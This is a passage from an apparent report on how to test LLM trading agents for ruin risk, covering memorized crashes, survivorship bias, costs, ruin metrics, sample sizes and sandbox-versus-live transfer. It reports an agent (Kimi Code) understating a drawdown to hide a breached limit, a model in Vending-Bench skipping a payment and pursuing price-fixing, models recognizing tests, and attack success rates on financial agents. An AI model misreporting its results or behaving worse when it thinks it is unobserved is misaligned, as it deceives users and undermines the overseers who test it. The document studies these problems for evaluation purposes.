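Correct timestamps do not help if the model learned during training what happened next. An agent that remembers the 2020 crash could stop borrowing in mid-February and come through it untouched, and the tester would learn nothing about how the agent handles a crash it has never read about.

Models memorize such periods. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after the end of its training data.

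But the agents did not seem to use this knowledge when they traded. All six models had training cutoffs after 2022, yet they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February 2020. They had cut this to 14% by the low on 23 March, and had raised it to only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. An agent with a perfect memory of 2020 would have sold at the peak and bought at the low. A different prompt might still get the models to use what they remember.

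When an agent is tested on a crash it has read about, a failure is therefore more informative than a pass, because memory may explain why it survived but not why it emptied its account. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), who build investment agents for institutions, say in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* that such systems "cannot be completely backtested" for this reason.

Hiding names and dates reduces the problem but can introduce another. rta-bench-1 ran each period both with real names and in a disguised version, which replaced company names with codes, numbered the days and rescaled prices to start at 100. In 38 of 43 pairs, the agent had more exposure to the market when it saw the real names. A tester who runs only the disguised version may therefore see a more cautious agent than customers get. The disguise is also incomplete, since a model can probably recognise a market that falls by a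 third in 23 trading days.

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. If the dates on the text are reliable, the model won't have memorized what happened in that period, but the test then evaluates this model rather than the one that will trade.

### Companies missing from the list

Suppose the shares of 100 companies fall by half. Eighty recover and double in price, and 20 go bankrupt. A backtest on companies that still exist today contains only the 80, so an agent that buys after such a fall always gains 100%. If the backtest includes all 100, the agent gains 60% on average, which still looks excellent. But if the agent puts its whole account into one share at a time, its chance of losing everything is 20% per purchase and 49% over three purchases.

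Survivorship bias, the error of testing only on assets that lasted, can matter far more for ruin than for average returns. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that this bias inflates investment funds' returns by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The effect on a short list of shares can be much larger. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1, chosen because they are large today, gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%.

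None of the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed reconstructed which assets a trader could have picked at the time, or described what happened to holdings that stopped trading. One, CryptoTrade, justified its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although its main tests took place in 2023.

Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a testing framework first released in 2025. It picks shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test year, including companies that later disappeared. They used it to re-run two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on more than 100 shares from 2004 to 2024. FinMem's developers had reported Sharpe ratios averaging about 1.6 on four well-known shares over six months in 2022 and 2023. The table shows the re-run results on randomly chosen shares, averaged over shares and years.

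| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35.1% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28.1% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 24.2% |

On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14% a year against 9.9% for buy and hold, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. Neither agent showed statistically significant skill. These figures are averages across separate single-stock accounts, so they don't show how many accounts came close to zero.

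The re-run of the original six months may be more worrying for a safety test. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla with a maximum drawdown of 10.8%. Li and colleagues got a gain of 5.3% and a drawdown of 36.4% with GPT-4o, and 19.9% and 30.1% with GPT-4o mini. Tripling the agent's bets would have lost roughly a third of the account at worst under the reported drawdown, but all of it under the GPT-4o drawdown.

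A tester who includes failed companies still has to decide what a share is worth when it stops trading. If the simulator pays out the last recorded price, the backtest still leaves out the remaining loss from the bankruptcy.

### Costs that use up the margin

Like funding payments, trading costs bring liquidation closer for an agent that borrows. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate that buying and then selling a position costs 0.1 to 0.2% of its value, or 25 to 50 percentage points a year for an agent that trades daily.

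At the lower figure, an agent with $1,000 that closes and reopens a $5,000 position every day pays $5 a day. If prices stay flat and the maintenance margin is 5%, the broker can liquidate the position after 150 trading days, when $250 is left. Interest of 6% a year on the borrowed $4,000 adds about $1 a day and shortens this to 126 days. Without leverage, the same daily trading costs about $250 over a year, and the account survives. In a backtest without costs, both accounts end the year with $1,000.

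Xu and colleagues report that costs lowered the Sharpe ratio of a reproduction of TradingAgents, a well-known system of cooperating agents, from 0.43 to 0.22. For a leveraged account, the tester has to deduct costs day by day and recheck the margin each time, because subtracting them from the final return would not show whether the account was liquidated along the way.

### The one configuration that survived

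Developers usually try many prompts, models and settings and report the best result. Gencay had GPT-4.1 compose 100 trading strategies and tested them on data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the same shares. From 2022 to 2025, the same strategy had a ratio of 0.18 and gained 4.7%, while buying and holding gained 40.8%.

A formula gives the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

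expected best = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Gencay's records contained 102 trials, including two reference strategies, so the term in brackets is about 2.5. With the value of s that Gencay observed, luck alone would produce a best Sharpe ratio of 1.21. The winning strategy exceeded this, but not by enough to pass at the 95% level, and its results in later years showed that the doubt was justified.

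Backtests need a separate correction for ruin. Suppose a developer tries 12 leveraged configurations, each with a 50% chance of liquidation during a one-year test. At least one will almost certainly survive, and the developer reports that one. Its chance of liquidation in the next year is still 50%. A tester should ask how many of the discarded configurations were liquidated, and test the chosen one on a period that wasn't used to select it.

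Developers may choose an agent's risk setting by its returns in a backtest. According to Xu and colleagues, FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that had the highest return in the test period. In a rising market, that method tends to select the riskiest setting.

Changing the end date can also change a result substantially. FinMem's reported gain of 23.3% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22% in a test that ended two months later, and its maximum drawdown nearly doubled, from 15% to 29.4%. Nguyen and Pham say the reversal came from a controlled re-run with FINSABER, but Li and colleagues took the 22% loss from the paper on a rival system, FinCon. Microsoft's shares rose during the extra two months, so the version of FinMem tested in the FinCon paper probably also traded differently.

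### When the agent writes the backtest

Agents increasingly write and run backtests for their users, and they can make all of these errors before anyone sees a result. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model played an investor who had a strategy in mind but revealed details only when asked. The agent had to find its own data, use nothing from after a set date, write the backtest and deliver a report. Programs then recalculated the results from the files.

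Four coding agents and a model without tools took part in 150 sessions, and none passed every check. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions. In 29 of these, the agent had not delivered the trades or the prices, so nobody could reconstruct the returns. In 15, it had used data from after the set date or executed trades before the signal that was supposed to trigger them.

One of the satisfied investors had asked for a stop at a 20% drawdown. The agent, Kimi Code, reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96%, but the account values in its own files showed 21.91%. The strategy had therefore exceeded the investor's limit, which the report concealed.

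The conditions were strict. Seventy percent of the agents' turns hit a five-minute time limit, and two sessions would have passed without two completeness checks that nearly every session failed. But if the only check had been a second language model's judgment of the conversation and the report, 17 of the 35 sessions would have passed. A tester should recalculate the drawdown from the trades and prices, and reject any backtest that doesn't include them.

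### Years that contain no crash

A backtest can avoid all these errors and still cover a period in which nothing terrible happened. Xu and colleagues could establish the length of continuous tests from real market prices for ten studies, and eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year.

Nguyen and Pham point to TradingAgents, whose Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 come from three months of rising prices in early 2024. Its maximum drawdown in those months was at most 2.1%, so even 20 times leverage would seem to risk only about 42% of the account.

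The next table applies the liquidation formula to the three periods in rta-bench-1. In each, an investor puts $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 of borrowed money into an S&P 500 fund just before its deepest fall of the period. The maintenance margin is 30%, so the broker can liquidate after a fall of 28.6%.

| Period | Fund's return over the period | Deepest fall | Investor's money at the low |
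|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | +12.1% | 8.9% | $8,220 |
| 2022 | −18.6% | 24.5% | $5,100 |
| 2020 | +17.2% | 33.7% | At most $4,286, after liquidation |

The only period that triggers liquidation also has the highest return, so sorting test years by return misses the danger. Li and colleagues call a calendar year a bear market if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%. Under this rule, 2020 and 2022 both count as "sideways", which leaves 2008 as the only bear year in two decades.

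They conclude that the agents take too much risk in falling markets, because FinMem's Sharpe ratio in bear years was −0.97 and FinAgent's −0.38, compared with −0.28 for buy and hold. But the Sharpe ratio is a poor guide when returns are negative. Ignoring the risk-free rate, a 10% loss with 10% volatility gives a ratio of −1, while a 20% loss with 40% volatility gives −0.5, so the larger loss gets the better score. The size of the losses would show whether the agents took too much risk.

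In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, all six models lost less than the market in 2022 because they held on average only 44% of their money in shares. Over all 91 runs, exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth shares accounted for a median of 78% of the return. No run showed significant skill, and the agents' trades did no better than random shares from the same sector. An agent's good return in a rising market therefore mostly reflects how much it had invested, and being heavily invested would hurt it in a crash.

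The benchmark also gave three models a margin account that allowed positions of up to twice their money. None borrowed, and they invested 47% on average. In Alpha Arena, where the prompt encouraged large positions, models borrowed heavily. A backtest in which an agent never borrowed doesn't show what it would do under a prompt that encouraged larger positions.

### No memory or no crash

Testing only on dates after a model's training cutoff, as StockBench does, prevents the model from relying on memory of the test period, but the available period gets shorter with each new model. The newest model in rta-bench-1, Claude Haiku 5.5, has a cutoff in June 2026, which leaves about five months for testing, all after that year's one notable sell-off, in March.

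An older model can be tested on a longer period after its training cutoff, but even the training data of Llama 3.2 3B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, may cover the events of 2020 and 2022. Testing on the 2020 crash without this problem would require a model trained before it, which nobody plans to deploy. Until the next crash, testers can't test a current model on a real crash that happened after its training cutoff.

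Live testing, with pretend or real money, also ensures that the agent can't have memorized the outcome, but the tester has to wait for a crash, and calendar years as bad as 2008 are rare. If the money is real, the owner also bears any losses.

### Invented crashes

Testers can instead write a crash that never happened. One simple way is to start with recent prices from after the cutoff and replace the market's part of each share's movement:

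invented return of a share = β × invented market return + the share's own recent movement

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If the invented market falls 30% at a steady rate over 15 days, a share with a β of 1.5 falls about 42%, before adding the share's own movement. This crash cannot be in the model's training data, and the tester can repeat it at different depths and speeds.

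A β estimated in calm months may be too low for a crash, when shares tend to fall together, so a portfolio of many shares looks safer than it is. The news also won't match the invented prices unless the tester invents news as well. This may matter less than expected, since in rta-bench-1's 2020 crash two models lost 16.6% with headlines and 15.9% without, a difference well within chance. But an agent that relies on news might see calm headlines during a collapse and conclude that it is in a test.

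A more complex generator can still have these problems. Xu and colleagues say market simulators need to be calibrated against real trades before anyone relies on how their prices respond to orders, but real crashes provide few examples.

Passing a test on invented crashes does not show how likely such crashes are, and the same is true of events inserted into a replay by hand. A developer who keeps adjusting the agent until it passes has fitted it to the invented crashes, just as other developers fit their agents to history. Keeping some of the crashes secret until the final test reduces this overfitting.

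Invented crashes are probably most useful alongside a real one. The tester can run the agent through the 2020 crash as recorded, then through several altered versions with the same depth and speed but different daily movements. If the agent survives the recorded crash but loses its account in most of the altered ones, it probably survived because it had memorized what happened in 2020.

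## Measuring ruin and deciding how many runs are enough

A tester whose sandbox includes crashes, margin calls and defaults still has to judge the agent from its runs. Most testers report the return, the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown. These measures describe only what has already happened, and all three can look their best just before an account fails.

### A fund that sold insurance

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated how it would have done at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund would have ended with 27 times its starting money, compared with 3.7 times for the S&P 500. (Lo lists these as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, which include the original money.) The table uses Lo's monthly returns and splits the record just before the fund's first serious loss.

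| | Fund to July 1998 | Fund, all eight years | S&P 500, all eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average month | +3.2% | +3.7% | +1.4% |
| Losing months | 2 of 79 | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −2.8% | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Maximum drawdown, from monthly values | 2.8% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | About 3.2 | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The strategy takes no skill. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. Every month the fund sold puts that expired within three months and would pay out only if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7%. It kept the premiums and usually paid nothing.

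Its first trade shows the risk. With $10 million of capital and the index at 387.04, the fund sold puts on 230,000 units of the index at a fixed price of 360, and collected $1.06 million. If it held them until they expired, its result would depend on the index as follows:

| Index at expiry | Fund's result |
|---|---|
| Unchanged or 5% lower | +$1.06 million |
| 10% lower | −$1.62 million |
| 15% lower | −$6.07 million |
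| 20% lower | −$10.52 million |

A 19.4% fall in the S&P 500 would have used up all the capital. The index fell further than that in a single day in October 1987, but Lo's eight-year record contains no similar fall, so no statistic calculated from it could show this risk.

Lo also valued the fund only once a month, on the day options expired, so his results can't show whether it would have survived a sharp drop between those dates. Victor Niederhoffer, a real fund manager who had sold puts, lost everything when the market dropped on 27 October 1997 and his funds could not meet their margin requirements. In a letter to investors, reprinted in *Option strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2009), he wrote that one more day might have made a liquidation unnecessary. Lo's fund shows gains of 5.6% for that October and 4.6% for November because the drop fell between two valuation dates.

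Margin calls can reverse the ranking of such strategies. In an earlier version of the same paper, Santa-Clara and Saretto's *Option Strategies* (2004), selling puts together with calls, which pay out when the market rises, produced yearly Sharpe ratios as high as 1.69. Including margin calls turned the ratio for this kind of strategy negative.

### Arriving at the same strategy honestly

An agent could end up like Lo's fund without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose its owner asks for steady profits with few losing months. The agent tests strategies on recent prices and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. If the period contains no crash, selling crash insurance will probably score near the top. A developer who compares 50 prompts and keeps the one with the smoothest record is selecting in the same way, even if none of the agents identifies the risk.

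The agent doesn't need access to options either. Lo describes a second fund that traded only shares, partly with borrowed money. When one company's share price was $40, the fund held 7,057 shares. It held 33,013 when the price had dropped to $36.50 and 2,441 when it had risen to $41.25. Together, these trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put, although they look like buying on dips and taking profits. The fund traded 500 stocks this way, so even an investor with a full list of its positions would have had trouble seeing the risk.

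A reviewer who reads an agent's explanations would have the same problem, because "the price is lower, so I am buying more" sounds reasonable every time. The tester can instead plot the size of each position against the price and calculate what the account would lose if the price kept falling.

### Scores that reward gambling

Suppose an agent with $10,000 can choose between two options. The safe one gains 5% for certain. The gamble has a 30% chance of doubling the account and a 70% chance of emptying it. Which is better depends on the score:

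| Score | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | +5% | −40% |
| Average return, with every loss counted as zero | +5% | +30% |
| Chance of first place against five rivals who play safe | 17% | 30% |
| Average logarithm of final balance divided by starting balance | +0.049 | Minus infinity |

The second and third scores favour the gamble, although it loses 40% on average. A score that ignores the size of losses rewards an agent for increasing its volatility. Lo gives figures for a fund whose expected return is 10% before its worst yearly loss is capped at 20%. The cap raises the average return to 10.7% when volatility is 25%, and to 25.9% when volatility is 100%. A real fund would have to pay for such protection. If the cap exists only in the scoring, the more volatile agent scores higher even though its real average return is still 10%.

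Contests that reward only first place have a similar effect. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, analyse a game in which each player watches a private balance move at random and decides when to stop. A player whose balance reaches zero is out, and the highest final balance wins the only prize. If the random movement is fair, meaning that it neither gains nor loses on average, the share of players who finish with x or less is:

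F(x) = (x / (n × x₀))^(1/(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and x₀ is the starting balance. With six players who start with $10,000 each, the average final balance is still $10,000, but half the players finish with less than $1,875 and 61% lose more than half their money. No player could raise their chance of winning by being more careful. If they all kept their $10,000, any one of them could almost certainly win by playing until slightly ahead.

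Players gamble even when the odds are against them. Seel and Strack find that expected losses are largest when the odds are only slightly unfavourable, because players then gamble for longer. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss had people play a version of the game and found that they did gamble against the odds.

A language model may not take more risk to win a prize unless its prompt or training mentions one. Showing models their rank, as one mode of Alpha Arena did, might be enough. But a developer who deploys the winner of a short contest gets much the same result, because the winner is likely to be one of the agents that took the most risk.

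Scoring by the logarithm of wealth, as KellyBench does, removes this incentive. *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (2013) proves that, under some technical conditions, a person who accepts only gambles that don't lower the expected logarithm of their wealth will never see that wealth shrink to zero. Under this rule, Lo's fund would have refused its first trade if it had assigned any chance to a 20% fall by expiry. An agent that has seen only calm prices might put that chance at zero and accept the trade.

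Infinite scores are awkward to average, so it is better to leave ruined runs out of the average and report their number next to it. Replacing a zero balance with $1 makes the score finite, but it also lets a good enough return outweigh ruin. For a $10,000 account, ruin would then lower the score by 9.2 points. An agent with a 1% chance of ruin and a 20% gain otherwise would score 0.088, which beats the safe option's 0.049.

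*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) concludes that a score managers can't manipulate looks like an average of power utility, a family of formulas that includes the logarithm. But such a score still uses only recorded returns. Lo's fund had multiplied its money almost twelvefold by July 1998, so its logarithmic score was also excellent.

### Five measures that register ruin

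The most direct measure is the share of runs that end in ruin within a stated period. The tester has to define ruin in advance, for example as a balance too small to place the exchange's minimum order.

Time to ruin measures how quickly ruin happens, but averaging it over only the ruined runs is misleading. Suppose two of ten runs end in ruin, on days 20 and 40, and the other eight survive to the end of the test on day 50. The average time to ruin is 30 days, which makes the agent look much worse than it is. The tester should instead divide the two ruins by the total number of days at risk (20 + 40 + 8 × 50 = 460), which gives one ruin per 230 days if the risk of ruin stays constant.

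Runs that end without liquidation also provide evidence about the risk of ruin. At every moment in a run, the tester can calculate how far prices would have to move to trigger liquidation, and record the smallest distance. Dividing that distance by the asset's typical daily move makes different assets comparable, since a 10% fall is rare for an index fund but may take a small cryptocurrency only a day or two. If two agents both survive 25 runs, but one came within a single day's typical move of liquidation in nine of them, the other is probably safer. With isolated margin, the tester should also record how much of the account was committed as margin for the position.

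The fourth measure is the loss beyond the deposit, which the owner would still owe at the end. In the 20% fall, Lo's fund would have owed $520,000. The tester should report the largest debt as well as the average, because most runs will end with none.

Finally, the tester can revalue the account under a fixed list of market shocks. Lo argues that a single estimate of next week's loss, such as $10 million, may be less informative than knowing that the fund would lose $100 million if the S&P 500 fell by at least 5% and $1 million otherwise. According to Santa-Clara and Saretto, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange sets its members' margins this way, revaluing each account under 14 combinations of price and volatility changes, plus two price moves three times the usual range. The exchange counts only a third of the loss in those two extreme cases, but a safety test should count all of it.

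Revaluing saved positions requires no further calls to the language model, so a tester can do it for every day of every run. The result shows what the agent was exposed to, but the tester has to run the agent through the shock to see how it would have reacted.

### How many runs a claim needs

An agent with a 2% chance of ruin each month will usually pass a short test. Fifty calendar days are about 1.64 months, so the agent's chance of surviving a test that long is 0.98^1.64, or 97%. Its chance of surviving three years is 0.98^36, or 48%.

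Repeating the test helps, but less than one might hope. If p is the chance of ruin per run, the chance of seeing no ruin in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 25 runs without ruin, the upper limit on the chance of ruin per run is 11.3%. The agent may be much safer than that, but the test hasn't shown it. The limit applies only to runs of the same length. If each run lasted 50 days and the danger is constant, an 11.3% chance per run becomes a 58% chance over a year.

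The next table shows how many independent runs are needed to support a claim at 95% confidence. Each run must last as long as the period in the claim.

| Claimed chance of ruin | Runs if none may end in ruin | Runs if one may |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The sample claim about a Robinhood account sets a limit of 1% a year and therefore needs at least 299 simulated years. A KellyBench run can cost roughly $2,000, and at that price the simulations would cost about $600,000.

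A safe agent can easily fail such a test. An agent whose true chance of ruin is half the permitted level passes the version that permits no ruins only about 22% of the time, and the version that permits one ruin about 32% of the time. A developer who wants a good agent to pass needs either more runs or an agent whose chance of ruin is well below the limit.

Before starting, the tester has to choose how many runs to do and how many may end in ruin, because someone who adds runs until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad agent. Barton and colleagues report a similar problem in the DXAP research with a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. As they rechecked it with new data, it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Depending on when they stopped, they could have announced a finding or dismissed it.

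Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Lo calculates that estimating a 5% yearly chance with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

### Many runs over the same market days

These numbers assume independent runs, but most testers run an agent many times over the same dates. Suppose each test period has a 2% chance of including a crash, and the agent loses everything in any crash. Twenty-five runs over 25 unrelated periods have a 40% chance of including at least one ruin, but 25 runs over the same period have only a 2% chance, because the crash affects either all of them or none.

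Repeated runs over the same days are still useful for finding mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a malformed order. They say almost nothing more about the market. For averages, a standard formula gives the number of independent runs that n equally correlated runs are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on the same language model have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In this formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68, and with that correlation 25 agents would still match only 1.4 independent forecasters.

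Counting trades instead of runs makes the problem worse. Barton and colleagues found that treating DXAP's positions as independent made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. For an average, the 6,400 positions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The researchers also found that shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes changed one result from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21, and another from a gain of $9 to a loss of $75.

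One remedy is to treat the day as the unit of analysis. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes drawing whole calendar days at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original record, and then recalculating the average profit. Doing this 4,000 times gives a range of averages, which shows how much the average depends on which days were in the sample. If this range and a trade-by-trade test disagree, the paper recommends trusting the range.

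The method works less well for ruin. If the record contains no crash, neither will any of the 4,000 samples. Drawing single days also breaks up declines that lasted for weeks, and such a decline may be what would have exhausted the account's margin. For ruin, the tester should count separate market periods, each long enough to contain a whole crash and its aftermath.

A low correlation between two agents' returns doesn't prove that they will fail independently. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated except during a catastrophe, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. If the catastrophe's effect has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary fluctuations, the overall correlation is less than 1%, but during the catastrophe it is about 91%.

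Simulated markets can supply independent runs. Xue compared an agent with and without risk controls in 120 separate artificial markets. The controls lowered the average return by 4.5 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 1.5 points, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But that statistical confidence applies only to markets generated by the same program. If the program makes crashes too rare or too mild, simulating more markets will not correct the error.

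It helps to compare two agents on the same random events, because this removes differences in luck between them. Wang and Saxena used 50 matched pairs of runs for each comparison, and in each pair both settings faced the same price noise and the same shock. The pairs should still differ from one another.

### Sampling crashes more often

Waiting for rare failures is expensive even in a simulator. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that fails in 0.036% of simulated runs, so it takes about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. The usual solution, importance sampling, is to run dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then give them less weight:

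weight = real probability of the scenario / probability of choosing it in the test

estimated chance of ruin = sum of the weights of all ruined runs / number of runs

Suppose 2% of years contain a crash. In 200 ordinary runs, only about four would include one. The tester instead runs 100 crash years and 100 calm years, so each crash run gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each calm run a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If 60 crash runs and no calm runs end in ruin, the estimated chance of ruin is 60 × 0.04 / 200, or 1.2% a year.

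The result can still depend on the calm runs. A single ruin among them would add almost one percentage point to the estimated chance of ruin. Even with no ruins, 100 calm runs can't rule out a 3% chance of ruin in a calm year, so this test doesn't support a claim that the chance of ruin is below 1%. Extra crash runs make the estimate for crash years more precise but don't reduce the uncertainty about calm years.

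A tester may not know which scenarios are dangerous for a particular agent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which deals with rare errors by language models, starts with a broad sample, finds the failures, and shifts later samples towards similar cases. It also mixes in cases from the ordinary distribution. If these make up a tenth of the sample, no run can have a weight above ten, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture and describes the trade-off between sampling known danger zones, which produces more failures to learn from, and sampling ordinary cases, which covers the remaining scenarios. A scenario that the simulator never generates, such as an exchange that stops paying, adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is in reality.

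The weights also depend on how often crashes happen, which the test cannot measure. The estimate in the example falls to 0.3% if crashes occur in 0.5% of years instead of 2%, and rises to 3% if they occur in 5% of years. In the 2004 version of their paper, Santa-Clara and Saretto had one crash in 17 years of data. That is about 6% a year, but treating the years as independent gives a 95% range of 0.15% to 29%. With a 60% chance of ruin in a crash year, the yearly chance of ruin from crashes could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%, and running more simulations would not narrow that range.

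A tester should therefore publish the two numbers separately, for example "60 of 100 crash years ended in ruin" and "we assume a crash in 2% of years". A reader who thinks crashes are more common can then redo the calculation without rerunning the agent.

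## Deciding whether a sandbox verdict carries over to live money

A sandbox result describes how an agent behaves in a simulator. It also applies to a live account if the two don't differ in anything that affects the chance of ruin. A tester can check for most such differences before the agent trades real money.

### Five conditions and their checks

| What must match | Check | If the check fails |
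|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | List every tool and order type that the live account accepts, and try each one in the sandbox | The verdict does not cover the missing actions; block or test them |
| Consequences | Feed a week of live orders into the sandbox and compare balances, fees and liquidation prices | Correct the simulator and repeat the runs |
| Market states | Confirm that the runs include crashes, price jumps, higher margin requirements and false news | The verdict covers only the conditions in the runs |
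| Prompts and settings | Compare the full text that the model receives, the model version and every setting | Treat the live agent as a different, untested agent |
| Behavior with real money | Give the agent the same situations labeled as paper and as live | If it takes more risk in the live version, the pass does not transfer |

A sandbox that has the same tools as the live system but lets every call through is not a close enough match. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated financial workflows, such as lending and payments, with permission checks and records that an agent could change. They judged each attack by what happened to those records, not by what the agent wrote. Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% against Qwen3-Max. Even the lower figure understates the danger, because a real attacker can try again. At least one of eight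 attack techniques worked on Haiku for 26% of the benchmark's 107 weaknesses.

The market states in a sandbox should include false news. Wang and Saxena showed three models an unsourced report that regulators were investigating a company whose shares they held. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Luna never traded without a headline, so a sandbox without false news would have made it look harmless.

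Small differences in the prompt can also change an agent's decisions. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, even though Nof1 had explained the order in the prompt. An agent could therefore make different trades in a sandbox and a live system if the two format the same data differently.

The account balance is also part of the prompt. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes games in which changing only the payoff units shifted one model's cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points, and different models often moved in opposite directions. Those games involved no trading, but an agent tested with $100,000 may also act differently with $1,000.

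### Whether models recognize tests and act on it

Current models can often tell a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. But the researchers did not measure whether models notice a test without being asked, or whether they act differently when they do.

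In one financial experiment, Gemini made different decisions when it recognized a past event. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini this tweet, it sold its shares in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers named the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" in the tweet with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had recognized the event, rather than recognizing that it was being tested, but a tester who used the original tweet would have wrongly concluded that it could resist false news.

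Models may also behave worse when they believe nobody will be hurt. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business run by Claude Fable 5. The model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it in the same run.

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that models behave very differently in real life. That does not show that the models' beliefs caused the difference, because real customers are also harder to deal with. Anthropic reports that its employees goaded a Claude-based shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

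By contrast, telling models that their choices have stakes tends to make them more cautious. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had nine models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with even odds. In some versions, the prompt added that the tokens would determine a reward, such as $10 per token for a person. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one such consequence, nearly always by taking less risk.

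The largest change replaced tokens for the model itself with money for a person. After this change, the guaranteed amount that Kimi K3 considered as good as the gamble fell by 1.42 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 0.27. GPT-5.6 did not respond to the change. But it became strongly risk-averse when a similar choice concerned a teachers' pension fund, so a model that ignores stakes in an abstract game may still respond to them in a financial task. No real money depended on any of these answers.

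Evidence from other high-stakes tasks is mixed on whether models act differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other episodes. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and poured a hazardous liquid after guessing that the testers wanted it to.

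*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that altered a model's awareness of being tested, with effects that varied in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict because the model seemed to recognize the test.

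If an agent recognizes the sandbox, a tester therefore can't assume that the result is too favorable or that it is too harsh. An agent's failure to mention a test is little evidence that it hasn't recognized one, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones.

### Making the sandbox less obvious and measuring what remains

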